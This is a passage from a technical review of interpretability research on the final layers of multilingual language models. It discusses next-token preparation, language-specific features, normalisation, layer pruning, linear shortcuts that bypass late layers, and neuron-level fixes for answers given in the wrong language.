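In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) present evidence for next-token preparation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B all 144 questions of the form "two months from March is" and compared the scores of the 12 month names. Llama's answers were correct 95% of the time, Mistral's 85% and Qwen's 70%.

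They tried two ways of changing the answer at each layer. To change the input, they added the difference between the average states of two month names, such as March and May, at the position of "March". To change the prediction, they grouped the prompts by the month the model chose and added the difference between two groups' average last-position states at that position. The input change worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the prediction change worked in the last third.

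Haim and McNamee call this a sharp transition from processing context to forming predictions. It arises partly because attention copies the month to the last position, after which changing the month at its original position is too late to affect the prediction. The transition is also separate from the adjacent-layer jump. It begins around layer 21 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas the jump usually comes in the last layer or two.

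Haim and McNamee also tested the direction and length of the final-position state separately. Replacing only the direction still changed the prediction in the late layers, but changing only the length failed to do so at every layer. This failure is inevitable at the very end, because the final normalisation removes differences in length. The failure in earlier layers is more informative, since the direction of a longer state is harder for the remaining layers to change.

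They found a related pattern in ordinary Wikipedia text by comparing pairs of states at different tokens. In the late phase, states separated by a smaller angle had more similar next-token probabilities. They found no such relationship in the early layers, and no consistent one when they shuffled the words.

The direction of a late state therefore affects which token the model predicts, at least for one English task with 12 possible answers. This could also explain some of the late divergence between languages. A sentence and its translation usually continue with different tokens, so their states should separate in the layers just before the prediction. The states of two English paraphrases with different next words should separate for the same reason, so comparing translations with paraphrases would show how much of the late divergence is specific to language.

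### Features that carry the output language

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested conversion more directly by training models on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Their main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up 20% to 90% of the training text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. They also trained one model on equal amounts of those four languages and no English.

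They analysed the models with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs from a small number of active "features", each of which responds to some pattern in the text. A feature read from one layer can contribute to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so researchers can trace its effects through the model.

Harrasse and colleagues scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages. In the 12-layer models, features were more language-specific in the early layers, more multilingual in the middle and more language-specific again near the end. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, and its features were most multilingual in layers 5 and 6, so late language-specific processing does not require the model to work through English first. Four-layer models trained on children's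 stories did not show the pattern, perhaps because they had too few layers.

In the last layers, a few features were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their own language. Harrasse and colleagues switched off these features for one language and added those of another, at strengths taken from a translated prompt. The corresponding word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but making it the top prediction usually required further changes. The late features therefore only partly determine the output language.

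These features seem to use information from earlier in the model. Harrasse and colleagues traced much of their activity back to early-layer features and the token embeddings. This is consistent with the finding that probes can identify the language at nearly every layer. This evidence suggests that the last layers turn an existing language signal into word scores without needing to identify the language again.

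The method cannot explain how attention helps choose a language, because the transcoder reproduces only the MLPs and the tracing holds each prompt's attention pattern fixed. The models are also small, although the rise and fall in multilingual features appeared in Llama-3.2-1B too.

A feature that is active on most Arabic tokens adds a similar vector to most Arabic states, as a preference for common Arabic words would. The frequent features that Harrasse and colleagues found could therefore be related to the outlier dimensions in Macocco and colleagues' decoders, with each language having its own set of favoured words. English had fewer of these features than other languages in models where it dominated the training text. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that English is the default in those models and so needs less of an explicit signal.

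### Large activations and normalisation

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that the residual stream of a pre-norm model can grow with little effect on the forward computation. But this growth cannot explain the jump, because it makes the stream's direction harder to change in the late layers.

The removal of very large values could explain part of the sharp change in the last layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studies massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates at a few positions, mostly the first token and punctuation. Unlike the outlier dimensions that Macocco and colleagues describe, massive activations don't affect most tokens. One or two early layers add them, and the last few layers cancel them by adding similar values of opposite sign. The last layer's MLP does this in Llama-3-8B, and the second-to-last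 layer's MLP does it in Llama-2-7B.

Cancelling one large value can turn a state sharply. If a state is (1000, 10) and the last layer adds (−1000, 0), the result is (0, 10), a turn of about 89 degrees. But if this happens to only a few tokens, it has a limited effect on the average. In a 100-token passage where three tokens turn by a right angle and the rest don't turn at all, the average displacement is 0.015, which adds at most 1.5 to the jump rate. Llama-3.2-1B has a rate of 20.6, so most of its jump must come from ordinary tokens.

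The effect on comparisons between languages could be larger. If a researcher averages the states of a 20-token sentence and the first token's state contains a value of 1,000, that value adds 50 to the average, which may be enough to dominate the cosine similarity. All sentences would then look alike through the middle layers and seem to diverge when the last layers cancel the large value. This could partly explain why unrelated sentences sometimes follow the same similarity curve as translations.

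Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed in their normalisation, each on 100 billion tokens. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard pre-norm model. It fell to 520 when they added a second normalisation to each block's output, and to 153 when they replaced normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate. All three models predicted text about equally well, so a model needs neither the large values nor their cancellation to do so. Measuring the turn across the last layer of these models would show how much of the jump depends on the large values.

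Late cancellation of extreme values is not universal. In the standard model that *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) used for comparison, these values kept rising up to the output. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a model with a separate residual stream reserved for the unembedding. Massive activations still appeared in this model, which makes it less likely that they arise because one stream has to serve both the later layers and the unembedding.

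The final normalisation may encourage a late change in the state's direction in another way. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) shows that this normalisation removes any direct benefit from making the last state longer. Without it, a model can become more confident simply by lengthening the state. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73. Doubling the state's length doubles both scores and raises this probability to 0.88. With the normalisation, the longer state gives the same scores, so for a given unembedding and set of gains, the last layer can improve the prediction only by changing the state's direction.

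When Kanavalau and colleagues removed the final normalisation from small models trained on simple stories, the scores grew rapidly. Adding a loss term that held the state's length near a target largely prevented this, and the resulting models' losses were only 0.8% to 1.8% higher than those of standard models. These experiments show that the final normalisation affects the state's length. If it also causes part of the jump, a model trained with neither the normalisation nor a length target should turn its state less in the last layer.

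It does not make a jump unavoidable, since Shibata and colleagues' penalty removed the jump from models that kept their final normalisation.

### Shared and separate embeddings

A model that shares one matrix between its input and output represents a token the same way at both ends. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that in models with separate matrices, a token's input and output vectors are nearly at right angles, so the layers have to move the state from the input arrangement to the output arrangement. If most of this change happened in the last layer, models with separate matrices should have larger jumps.

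Published jump rates don't support this. Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B have the highest last-layer rates, and both share their input and output embeddings. Qwen3-32B, which *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists as having separate embeddings, has a rate only about a third as high. Size could explain the difference, since sharing is more common in small models. At similar sizes, the rates are close. For example, Pythia 1B, which has separate embeddings, has a rate close to that of OLMo 1B, which was probably measured in the version that shares them.

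Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a single matrix shared between input and output and one with separate matrices. After fitting a linear map, they found that the shared matrix was more similar to the separate output matrix, or unembedding (0.72), than to the separate input matrix (0.53). In another training run, about 70% of the early training signal to the shared matrix came from the output side.

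Sharing had its main effect at the start of the model. A tuned lens at the input differed from the final prediction by 9.2 bits in the shared version and 7.0 in the separate one, and the gap narrowed with depth. Lopardo and colleagues compared only one run of each version, and the two used different editions of the training text. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that sharing causes the late changes.

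Sharing one matrix between the input and output embeddings may affect how a model favours common words. Of Macocco and colleagues' eight models, only OPT-13B and Gemma-9B share their embeddings, and only these two lost almost no accuracy without their outlier dimensions. In a shared matrix, the large entries that favour common words would also enter the model whenever it reads those words, which might make training less likely to produce such entries. But the two models also differ from the others in that Gemma-9B was trained partly to imitate another model and OPT-13B uses an older kind of MLP.

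### Which causes explain which shifts

The causes have very different amounts of support for each shift.

| Cause | Adjacent-layer jump | Late language divergence | Vocabulary switch | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token preparation | likely | likely, when next words differ | likely | Changing a late state's direction changes the predicted month |
| Preference for common words | possible | possible, if it differs by language | possible, if it differs by language | Removing outlier dimensions changes English predictions |
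| Conversion to a language | unnecessary, but may add to it | likely | likely | Exchanging late features favours another language's words |
| Final normalisation | may encourage or exaggerate it | can imitate it | unlikely alone | Mathematical argument and small trained models |
| Cancelling massive activations | probably a small part | can imitate it in averages | unlikely | Matching depth of cancellation |
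| Shared or separate embeddings | neither is necessary | unknown | unknown | Comparisons between existing models |

The experiments that intervened on months, common words and language features measured effects on the output but not the angle across the last layer, so the links from these causes to the jump remain correlational or theoretical. Shibata and colleagues' penalty did change the angle, but this doesn't show what the last layer was doing when it turned the state. The link between embeddings and the jump is also only a correlation across models.

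Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by splitting the vector that the last layer adds into three parts: its average over all texts, each language's average difference from that overall average, and the remainder, which varies with context. A large overall average would suggest a general preference or a cancellation. Large language differences would suggest conversion or language-specific common words, and a large remainder would suggest preparation for the particular next token. Removing each part in turn would show how much of the jump it produces and what the model's output loses without it.

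## Removing or bypassing the last layers

A layer can change the predicted word while turning the hidden state only slightly. Removing the layers that turn the state least, as researchers often do to make a model smaller, can therefore affect the output more than they assume. A last layer with a large jump is not necessarily essential either, because a layer can turn the state a long way without changing the word.

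### Large turns and small ones

Suppose a model has three words, A, B and C, with unembedding rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The state (2, 1, 0) gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The last layer then adds 10 to the third coordinate. The cosine between the old and new states is 5/(√5 × √105), or about 0.22, so the state turns by about 77 degrees. But every row has a 1 in the third coordinate, so every score rises by 10 and the ranking stays the same.

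| State | Scores without normalisation | Probabilities with final normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 2, 1, 0 | 59.8%, 27.5%, 12.7% |
| (2, 1, 10) | 12, 11, 10 | 39.1%, 33.0%, 27.9% |

Without the final normalisation, the probabilities would not change either, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. With normalisation and equal gains, the model divides the longer state by a larger number, which shrinks those differences and flattens the probabilities. The model would still write A if it always picked the most probable word, but it would write B or C more often if it sampled from the probabilities.

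A small turn can also change the top word, as in the earlier example with "cat" and "chat". If two words are nearly tied, as an English word and its translation might be around the vocabulary switch, a turn of less than 3 degrees is enough. For example, moving the state from (2, 1.9, 0) to (2, 2.1, 0) changes the top word from A to B.

### How well the angle predicts importance

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that the angle between the states before and after a layer can be a very bad guide to the layer's importance. For any set of labelled examples and any small number ε, the paper constructs a decoder that labels every example correctly but gets every label wrong when one layer is removed. That layer turns the state less than any other, and one minus the cosine of its angle is ε.

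The simplest version of their construction needs only three coordinates. The first two are the scores of the right and wrong labels, and the third affects neither. With round numbers, it works like this:

| Step | State | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 100) | 89 degrees |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 100) | 0.6 degrees |
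| Layer 3 multiplies the first coordinate by 101 and subtracts 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 89 degrees |

Removing layer 2 leaves layer 3 with nothing to amplify, so the final state is (0, 1, 0) and the wrong label scores highest. If layer 1 is removed instead, the final state is (101, 1, −100) and the right label still scores highest, even though layer 1 had turned the state by almost 90 degrees.

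The theorem covers only intermediate layers, and later layers can amplify small changes made there. It also shows only that such models can exist. Hinostroza and colleagues tested trained models by removing single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measuring accuracy on ten datasets. Removing layers that turn the state more tended to lower accuracy more. The correlation between a layer's turn and the resulting change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, so the turn accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation. OLMo's layer 16 barely turns the state, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66%.

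They also report that ranking layers by angle gave the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Requiring an exact match is a strict test, because a random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time. The share of cases that they count as substantial errors, 53.6%, is more informative.

None of these figures covers the jump itself. Hinostroza and colleagues excluded the first two and last two layers because they considered them outliers and obviously important. They did test a few other late layers. In Pythia, blocks 17 to 31 look nearly irrelevant by angle, but removing some of them did significant damage. In Mistral, removing block 23 raised accuracy by about 25% on a set of maths problems and lowered it by about 6% on a set of coding problems. Block 31, which is the last block if they count from 0, became less important without block 23. They speculate that it had been correcting errors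 introduced by block 23.

### What models lose without late layers

Early removal experiments suggested that most layers were dispensable. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the real next token, clearly rose only when the first layer was removed. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) explained why deep layers should be easiest to remove. If the state changes slowly, removing a layer barely changes the next layer's input, and a deep layer has fewer layers after it for the error to affect. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy when a layer was deleted or two neighbouring layers were swapped. They proposed that the last layer sharpens the prediction by removing features no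 longer needed.

Researchers still commonly assume that a layer does little if it turns its input only slightly. Shao and colleagues relied on this assumption when they called some of Llama's late-middle layers idle. But people who design methods for removing or replacing layers often leave the last one unchanged. *SHARP* (2025), which replaces some layers with adjusted copies of others, keeps the original first and last layers because they may be important or behave differently. Because of this practice, there is little direct evidence on what happens when only the last layer is missing.

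The measured effect of removing layers also depends on the test. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that only the first few layers seemed critical when the test compared the probabilities of given answers, but that middle and deeper layers were indispensable when the model had to generate text.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed single layers from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then tested the models in English on maths problems, coding and summarising articles. Early and late layers mattered most for avoiding repetitive text. Without layer 24, Mistral still gave valid answers but then kept rambling. Removing a layer usually did little harm to summaries, but performance on maths and code sometimes collapsed even though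 the text remained fluent.

After a quarter of its layers were removed and it was retrained on the original model's answers, Llama recovered nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tests that required generated text. A layer can therefore seem unnecessary just because the test doesn't require the model to generate text.

In *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models*, Pandhare and Dhoka (2026) measured how much each layer changes the direction of the hidden state, using one minus the cosine between the layer's input and output. They ran Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B on English, Hindi, Marathi and Tamil Wikipedia articles, and took the states before the final normalisation. In the last third of the layers, excluding the final one, this change was 21% to 56% larger for the Indian languages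 than for English. The gap was always wider there than in the middle layers.

One would expect this if late layers convert content into a particular language. Tokenisation could also contribute, since Qwen uses about 1.5 tokens per English word, 5 per Hindi word and nearly 10 per Tamil word. Pandhare and Dhoka excluded the final layer as atypical, so they did not test whether the jump there depends on language.

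They then removed the layers with the smallest turns. When they used English text to choose six of Qwen's 28 layers, the six included the second-to-last layer. With Indian-language text, they would have removed a middle layer instead. Perplexity on the three Indian languages was 1.37 to 1.50 times as high when they chose layers using English text as when they used English, Hindi and Marathi together. They didn't compare perplexity on English, so the results don't show whether the second-to-last layer matters less for English.

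In Llama, both choices removed block 12, but one also removed block 13 and the other block 14, the second to last. Removing block 14 instead of block 13 was much better for Hindi and Marathi, but made perplexity on Tamil about 17 times as high. So the value of a late layer can depend strongly on the language. But the size of this effect may not mean much, because removing any of these pairs badly damages such a small model. When two or four layers were removed, choosing them by angle was even worse than choosing at random.

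### A correct answer that loses near the end

*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether replacing the last layers could improve a multilingual model's answers. A model may know a fact in English but get it wrong in another language. For example, LLaMA2 answered "多伦多" (Toronto) when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada.

They collected 2,619 facts of 20 kinds, such as capitals, official languages and places of birth, in 17 languages. Each prompt asks a question and ends with "The answer is:" or its translation. They tested LLaMA2-7B on 12 of the languages and BLOOM-560M, a much smaller model trained on a more even mixture of languages, on seven. An answer counted as correct only if all of it was right. Checking only the first token could miss errors, because "South America" and "Antarctica" begin with the same token in Chinese, and BLOOM confused them.

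They compared hidden states at the last token of the prompt. Cosine similarity between English and the other languages peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers, then fell, starting at layer 28 of 32 in LLaMA2 and layer 19 of 24 in BLOOM. The fall begins too early for the final normalisation to be its only cause. In LLaMA2, some of the high similarity in the early layers is an artefact of most prompts ending with the same colon.

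Wang and colleagues also compared prompts about different facts. Similarity between prompts about different kinds of fact, such as a capital and an official language, dropped at around layer 9 in both models. Similarity between prompts about the same kind of fact with different answers, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain, began to drop at layer 12 in LLaMA2 and layer 15 in BLOOM. Only prompts about the same fact in two languages stayed similar until the drop in the late layers. The part of the state shared across languages therefore includes some information about the particular answer by the later middle layers.

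The logit lens results matched these findings. The correct answer rose in the ranking in both English and the target language, starting at about the layers where different answers separated. At layer 28 or 19, the English word began to fall while the target-language word kept rising.

In the failed cases, the correct answer also rose in rank through the middle layers. In many of the LLaMA2 examples, its English form ranked first at some point. In the final layers, a wrong answer in the target language came to rank above the correct one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model recalls the fact but makes the mistake while switching languages.

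The timing is weaker evidence than it seems that the switch between languages causes these errors. In every failed case the wrong answer ranks first at the end, so it must overtake the correct one at some layer. Words of the target language become prominent mainly in the last layers, so this would tend to show up there even if the error began earlier. Questions that the model gets wrong in English would be a useful control. If wrong English answers also overtake the correct ones only in the last layers, the switch between languages is probably not the cause.

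### A linear shortcut

To avoid these errors, Wang and colleagues replaced the last layers with a linear map, which predicts the final state $h_N$ from the state at an earlier layer $n$:

$$f(h_n) = \beta W h_n + b \approx h_N$$

They fitted one map per language, using 25 correctly answered questions of each kind. For each question, they calculated how the final state would respond to a small change in each coordinate of $h_n$. $W$ is the average of these responses, and $b$ is the average of what remains.

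Suppose the state has a single coordinate, and the later layers turn 3 into 10 and 3.1 into 10.2. The response is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 and the remainder is 10 − 2 × 3 = 4, so the map is 2x + 4. The factor $\beta$ scales the response, so $\beta = 1.5$ changes the map to 3x + 4, which increases the differences between prompts. Wang and colleagues added this factor because the average response tends to underestimate how much the final state changes.

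They tried more than a thousand combinations of starting layer, number of examples and $\beta$ for each language, and kept the settings with the highest accuracy. The best starting layer was 30 in LLaMA2 and 21 in BLOOM, so the map replaces only the last two or three layers. By then, similarity between languages has already begun to fall.

| Language | LLaMA2-7B accuracy (%) | Gain with shortcut (points) | BLOOM-560M accuracy (%) | Gain with shortcut (points) |
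|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.4 | 3.7 | 46.8 | 11.4 |
| Spanish | 78.4 | 2.7 | 43.6 | 11.3 |
| French | 78.1 | 4.3 | 46.9 | 9.2 |
| Dutch | 77.2 | 3.6 | – | – |
| Catalan | 77.0 | 3.6 | 41.5 | 6.9 |
| Hungarian | 75.7 | 3.4 | – | – |
| Vietnamese | 73.3 | 4.3 | 56.8 | 5.6 |
| Ukrainian | 70.5 | 4.3 | – | – |
| Russian | 67.0 | 5.7 | – | – |
| Japanese | 63.1 | 7.4 | – | – |
| Korean | 62.1 | 4.8 | – | – |
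| Chinese | 53.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 | 8.4 |
| Arabic | – | – | 31.6 | 6.4 |
| Average | 71.5 | 4.6 | 43.2 | 8.4 |

Accuracy also rose for all 20 kinds of fact in both models. BLOOM's answers about continents improved by far the most, from 18.7% to 55.7% correct. There are so few continents that a fairly crude adjustment could correct many of these answers.

Consistency, the overlap between the facts a model gets right in two languages, rose on average from 70.4% to 75.5% in LLaMA2 and from 54.2% to 60.3% in BLOOM. Higher accuracy may explain most of this improvement, since it automatically increases the overlap to some extent. If overlap means the facts correct in both languages divided by those correct in either, and errors in the two languages were independent, LLaMA2's gain in accuracy alone would raise consistency from about 56% to 61%.

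Fine-tuning on a similar number of examples did not work as well. Wang and colleagues give an average of 72.3% for fine-tuned LLaMA2, but their figures for the 12 languages average 68.5%, which is below the original model's average. In BLOOM, fine-tuning improved performance in English and reduced it in every other language.

### Do the skipped layers do harm?

The strongest evidence that the skipped layers lower accuracy comes from the languages where the best $\beta$ was 1. The map is then the average linear effect of those layers, without any exaggeration, and it still gained 4.3 points for Vietnamese in LLaMA2 and 11.3 for Spanish in BLOOM. Some of the ways the real layers differ from their average effect must therefore lower accuracy on these questions. The gains also can't come from memorising the fitted examples, since the model already answered those correctly.

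But the map is made from the layers it replaces, so it keeps much of what they do. Leaving them out entirely gives far worse results. For comparison, Wang and colleagues read the top tokens directly from the starting layer and translated them into the target language. In English, where translation shouldn't matter, this lowered LLaMA2's accuracy from 81.4% to 43.1%. The method may handle long answers badly, which would exaggerate the drop, but the result is no evidence that the last two layers are dispensable.

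The gains in English are also hard to explain as the result of fixing faulty conversion between languages. LLaMA2's middle layers favour English, so English answers should need the least conversion. Yet the shortcut reduced errors in English by about 20%, compared with 13% to 20% in the other languages. In BLOOM, English gained more than any other language.

Tuning probably contributed to the gains too. Wang and colleagues chose settings for accuracy and scored the result on the whole dataset, and they don't describe a separate set of questions for tuning. With 2,619 questions, this is unlikely to explain gains of 5 to 10 points, but it could explain part of the smaller ones. Every prompt also has the same form, so the map may work partly by favouring short, direct answers.

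The results therefore show that a fitted map does better than the last layers on this task, but they don't establish that the layers do harm. To test that, researchers could keep all the layers and fit a linear correction to the final state, with the same examples and the same amount of tuning. If this worked as well as the shortcut, skipping the layers would not explain the improvement. We can't settle the question with Shibata and colleagues' regulariser, because it changes how the whole model develops during training.

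### Newer models and free-form text

LLaMA2 and BLOOM are old models, and there appears to be no published test of the shortcut on a recent model or on longer text. Longer text would be a hard test because the map would have to work for ordinary words mid-sentence as well as for names after "The answer is:".

Evidence from one recent model suggests that skipping the last layers could remove correct answers. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) used the logit lens to track how models choose which document to cite when the documents are in different languages. In Qwen3-8B, the correct citation was ahead at layers 28 to 30 of 36, fell behind invalid ones just before the final two layers, and led again at the end. Skipping to the output from the point where it was behind would have preserved the error. The best layer to skip from probably has to be found separately for each model and task.

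Training the last layers is an alternative to bypassing them. In one of *LinguaMap*'s experiments, a model answered in the requested language only 24.5% of the time on average across six languages. One pass of fine-tuning on the last layer alone raised this to 99.7%. Average accuracy on the task barely changed, from 65.4% to 66.7%, but accuracy in Hindi fell from 49.0% to 23.1%. The last layer can therefore control the output language almost completely, but a model can still give wrong answers in the requested language.

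Improvements on short factual questions may also not carry over to free-form answers. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods meant to make OLMo-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B more consistent across 12 languages. The method that improved consistency most did not improve free-form generation.

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show how a model can lose the ability to write an answer it can still recognise. They removed half of the individual weights from Qwen3-8B, which lowered accuracy on free answers by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Of the Swahili questions that the original model could answer both freely and by multiple choice, the pruned model could answer 39% only by multiple choice. In such cases across all languages, the pruned model typically ranked the first token of the correct answer third or fourth.

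This pruning affected the whole model, so it doesn't show what the last layers do. But it shows that a small change near the top of the ranking can be enough to lose an answer, and that a multiple-choice test can miss the loss. A fair test of removing or bypassing the last layers would therefore have the model write full answers in several languages, and score both content and language.

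## Errors traced to the last layers

A multilingual model asked in Turkish for the capital of Australia may give the correct answer in English, or it may say in fluent Turkish that the capital is Sydney. *LinguaMap* found models that mostly avoid one of these failures but not the other. Qwen-3-32B answered 76% of Spanish multiple-choice exam questions correctly but wrote only 0.3% of its responses in Spanish. Bloom-7.1B responded to Hindi questions in Hindi 97% of the time but got only 11% right, worse than guessing among the four options.

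Researchers have traced both answers in the wrong language and answers with wrong content to the last layers. The evidence is stronger for answers in the wrong language, because some content errors begin in the middle layers.

### Answers in the wrong language

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) named this failure "language confusion" in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* and built a benchmark for it in 15 languages. Language confusion can affect a whole response, a line or a single word. Their main measure, the line-level pass rate, is the share of responses with no line in the wrong language, so a Korean response with one English line fails. They call the first token in the wrong language the confusion point.

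In six languages, including Arabic, Korean and Chinese, Llama 2 70B had an average pass rate of 98.5% before instruction tuning and 6.0% after it. The rate for Llama 3 70B fell from 94.7% to 12.1%.

These results are evidence against the idea that a late vocabulary switch is enough to cause confusion. Wendler and colleagues found that English words are more probable than words in the target language in Llama-2-70B until about ten layers before the end, yet before instruction tuning this model almost always wrote in the right language. However, the comparison overstates how well untuned models do, because a model passes if it continues a Korean prompt in Korean without answering it.

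The results of fine-tuning depend on the language of the data. Marchisio and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Command R, a Cohere model, on English instructions alone. Its pass rate in all 15 languages fell from 86.2% to 77.8%. When 10% of the instructions were in other languages, the rate rose to 98.3%.

Chance also contributes to these errors. Fifteen Chinese responses from the finished Command R contained nine confusion points. The model's uncertainty about the next token averaged 1.23 at these points and 0.36 elsewhere, so several tokens were often plausible where the confusion began. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes the choice of token more random, lowered the share of responses without stray English words from 97.2% to 86.5%. When chance leads to an English word, a word in the right language may have been only slightly less likely, or even more likely.

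### A switch that fails to happen

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, looked for the source of language confusion inside a version of Llama3-8B with instruction tuning but no special multilingual tuning. They applied the tuned lens just before each confusion point, where a response switches to the wrong language, and compared the results with those from responses that stayed in the right language. At every layer, they took the ten most probable tokens and separately added up the probabilities of those in English and those in the target language (Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish or Chinese).

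English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in both groups. In the correct responses, target-language tokens rose steeply and overtook English in the last few layers, while in the confused responses English remained dominant to the end. Nie and colleagues conclude that confusion in this model comes mainly from a failed transition to the target language in the last few layers.

The curves had to differ at the end, because the researchers sorted the responses by the language of the output and the tuned lens is trained to predict that output. Their similarity until so late is more informative. If the middle layers had already settled on English in the confused cases only, the tuned lens should have had a good chance of showing it. But identifying the language of single tokens is unreliable. Nie and colleagues used fastText for this, which Marchisio and colleagues had applied only to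 lines of more than four words because it is less precise on shorter text.

To measure the effect of the confusion point, Nie and colleagues then replaced the first wrong-language token with the corresponding token from a copy of Llama3-8B with multilingual instruction tuning, and let the original model continue. The line-level pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. The multilingually tuned model scored 96.8%, so changing one token closed a little over half of the gap between the two models.

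Most of the failed responses were probably in the wrong language almost throughout, since the share of correct lines (39.9%) was barely higher than the share of fully correct responses. If so, the replaced token was often the first word of the response, and an English opening makes more English likely. The experiment shows that one wrong token can lead to a whole response in the wrong language. It doesn't show which layers caused the error, because the replacement happens outside the network.

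### Switching off 100 neurons

To connect confusion to particular parts of the model, Nie and colleagues divided each MLP's output into the contributions of its neurons:

$$m^{l} = \sum_{k} c_k v_k$$

Each neuron $k$ has a fixed vector $v_k$, and its activation $c_k$ depends on the text. Llama3-8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer. The importance of a neuron is the amount by which it raises the log probability of the wrong-language token $w$:

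$$\mathrm{Imp}(k) = \log p(w \mid s + c_k v_k) - \log p(w \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the residual stream just before the MLP adds its output. If a neuron's contribution raises the probability of an English word from 0.10 to 0.12, its importance is log(1.2), or about 0.18.

The 300 most important neurons for each response were concentrated in the final layers. This is weak evidence about where confusion begins. The importance scores use probabilities obtained by applying the unembedding directly to each layer's state, so they measure only a neuron's direct effect on the output words. A neuron in layer 10 that pushed the later layers towards English would get a low score.

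Intervening in the model is a better test. Nie and colleagues chose 100 neurons for each language, set their activations to zero while the model wrote, and measured the share of lines in the right language. Choosing the neurons that most often appeared among the top 300 barely changed the average, from 35.7% to 35.8%. Choosing those with the highest total importance raised it to 67.1%. The best method chose the neurons whose importance fell most between the original model and the multilingually tuned copy, and it raised the average to 77.8%.

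Choosing neurons by frequency failed, and that failure is a useful control. Those neurons must also have been mostly in the late layers, so it is not enough to switch off just any 100 prominent late neurons. Many of them may simply help to produce words in general.

The table compares the best method with the other two remedies. All figures are percentages of lines in the right language.

| Language | Original Llama3-8B | One token replaced | 100 neurons off | Multilingual tuning |
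|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 74.5 | 95.4 | 97.1 | 99.8 |
| Chinese | 23.4 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| Hindi | 15.1 | 47.6 | 82.7 | 97.5 |
| German | 23.0 | 62.3 | 80.8 | 100.0 |
| Turkish | 37.5 | 55.5 | 57.3 | 96.9 |
| Japanese | 17.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 | 95.8 |
| Korean | 23.6 | 48.6 | 40.3 | 100.0 |
| Average of 14 languages | 35.7 | 71.4 | 77.8 | 97.9 |

In Nie and colleagues' results, the edited model comes within five points of the multilingually tuned one only in Portuguese, Chinese and Italian, though they describe it as matching multilingual tuning for most languages. The method also needs the tuned model to find the neurons, so it is more useful as an experiment than as a repair.

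The neurons seem to work on prompts other than those used to find them. When the researchers chose neurons with one set of prompts and tested them on another set in the same language, accuracy rose from 39.9% to 74.3%.

The evidence that editing leaves the model's other abilities intact is weaker. Accuracy on a sentiment test barely changed, from 98.4% to 98.2%. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, but it rose from 46% to 52% in Turkish and fell from 46% to 37% in Vietnamese. With three possible answers, guessing would give about 33%, so the model was weak at this task even before editing.

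Nie and colleagues measured fluency by the perplexity that a separate multilingual model assigned to the responses, where lower is better. It fell from 25.8 to 21.8 after the edit. But many of the original responses were in English and many of the edited ones were in other languages, so the comparison is partly between languages. These tests show that a small set of neurons helps cause language confusion in Llama3-8B, but not whether the edited model's answers were right.

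### Retraining only the last layers

*LinguaMap* describes repairing such errors by fine-tuning only the last two of Qwen-3-32B's 64 layers and only the last layer of Bloom-7.1B. The training data were 2,000 exam questions on business subjects in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, with worked reasoning in the language of each question. The researchers then tested the models on other subjects (MMLU), maths problems (MGSM) and questions about a passage (XQuAD).

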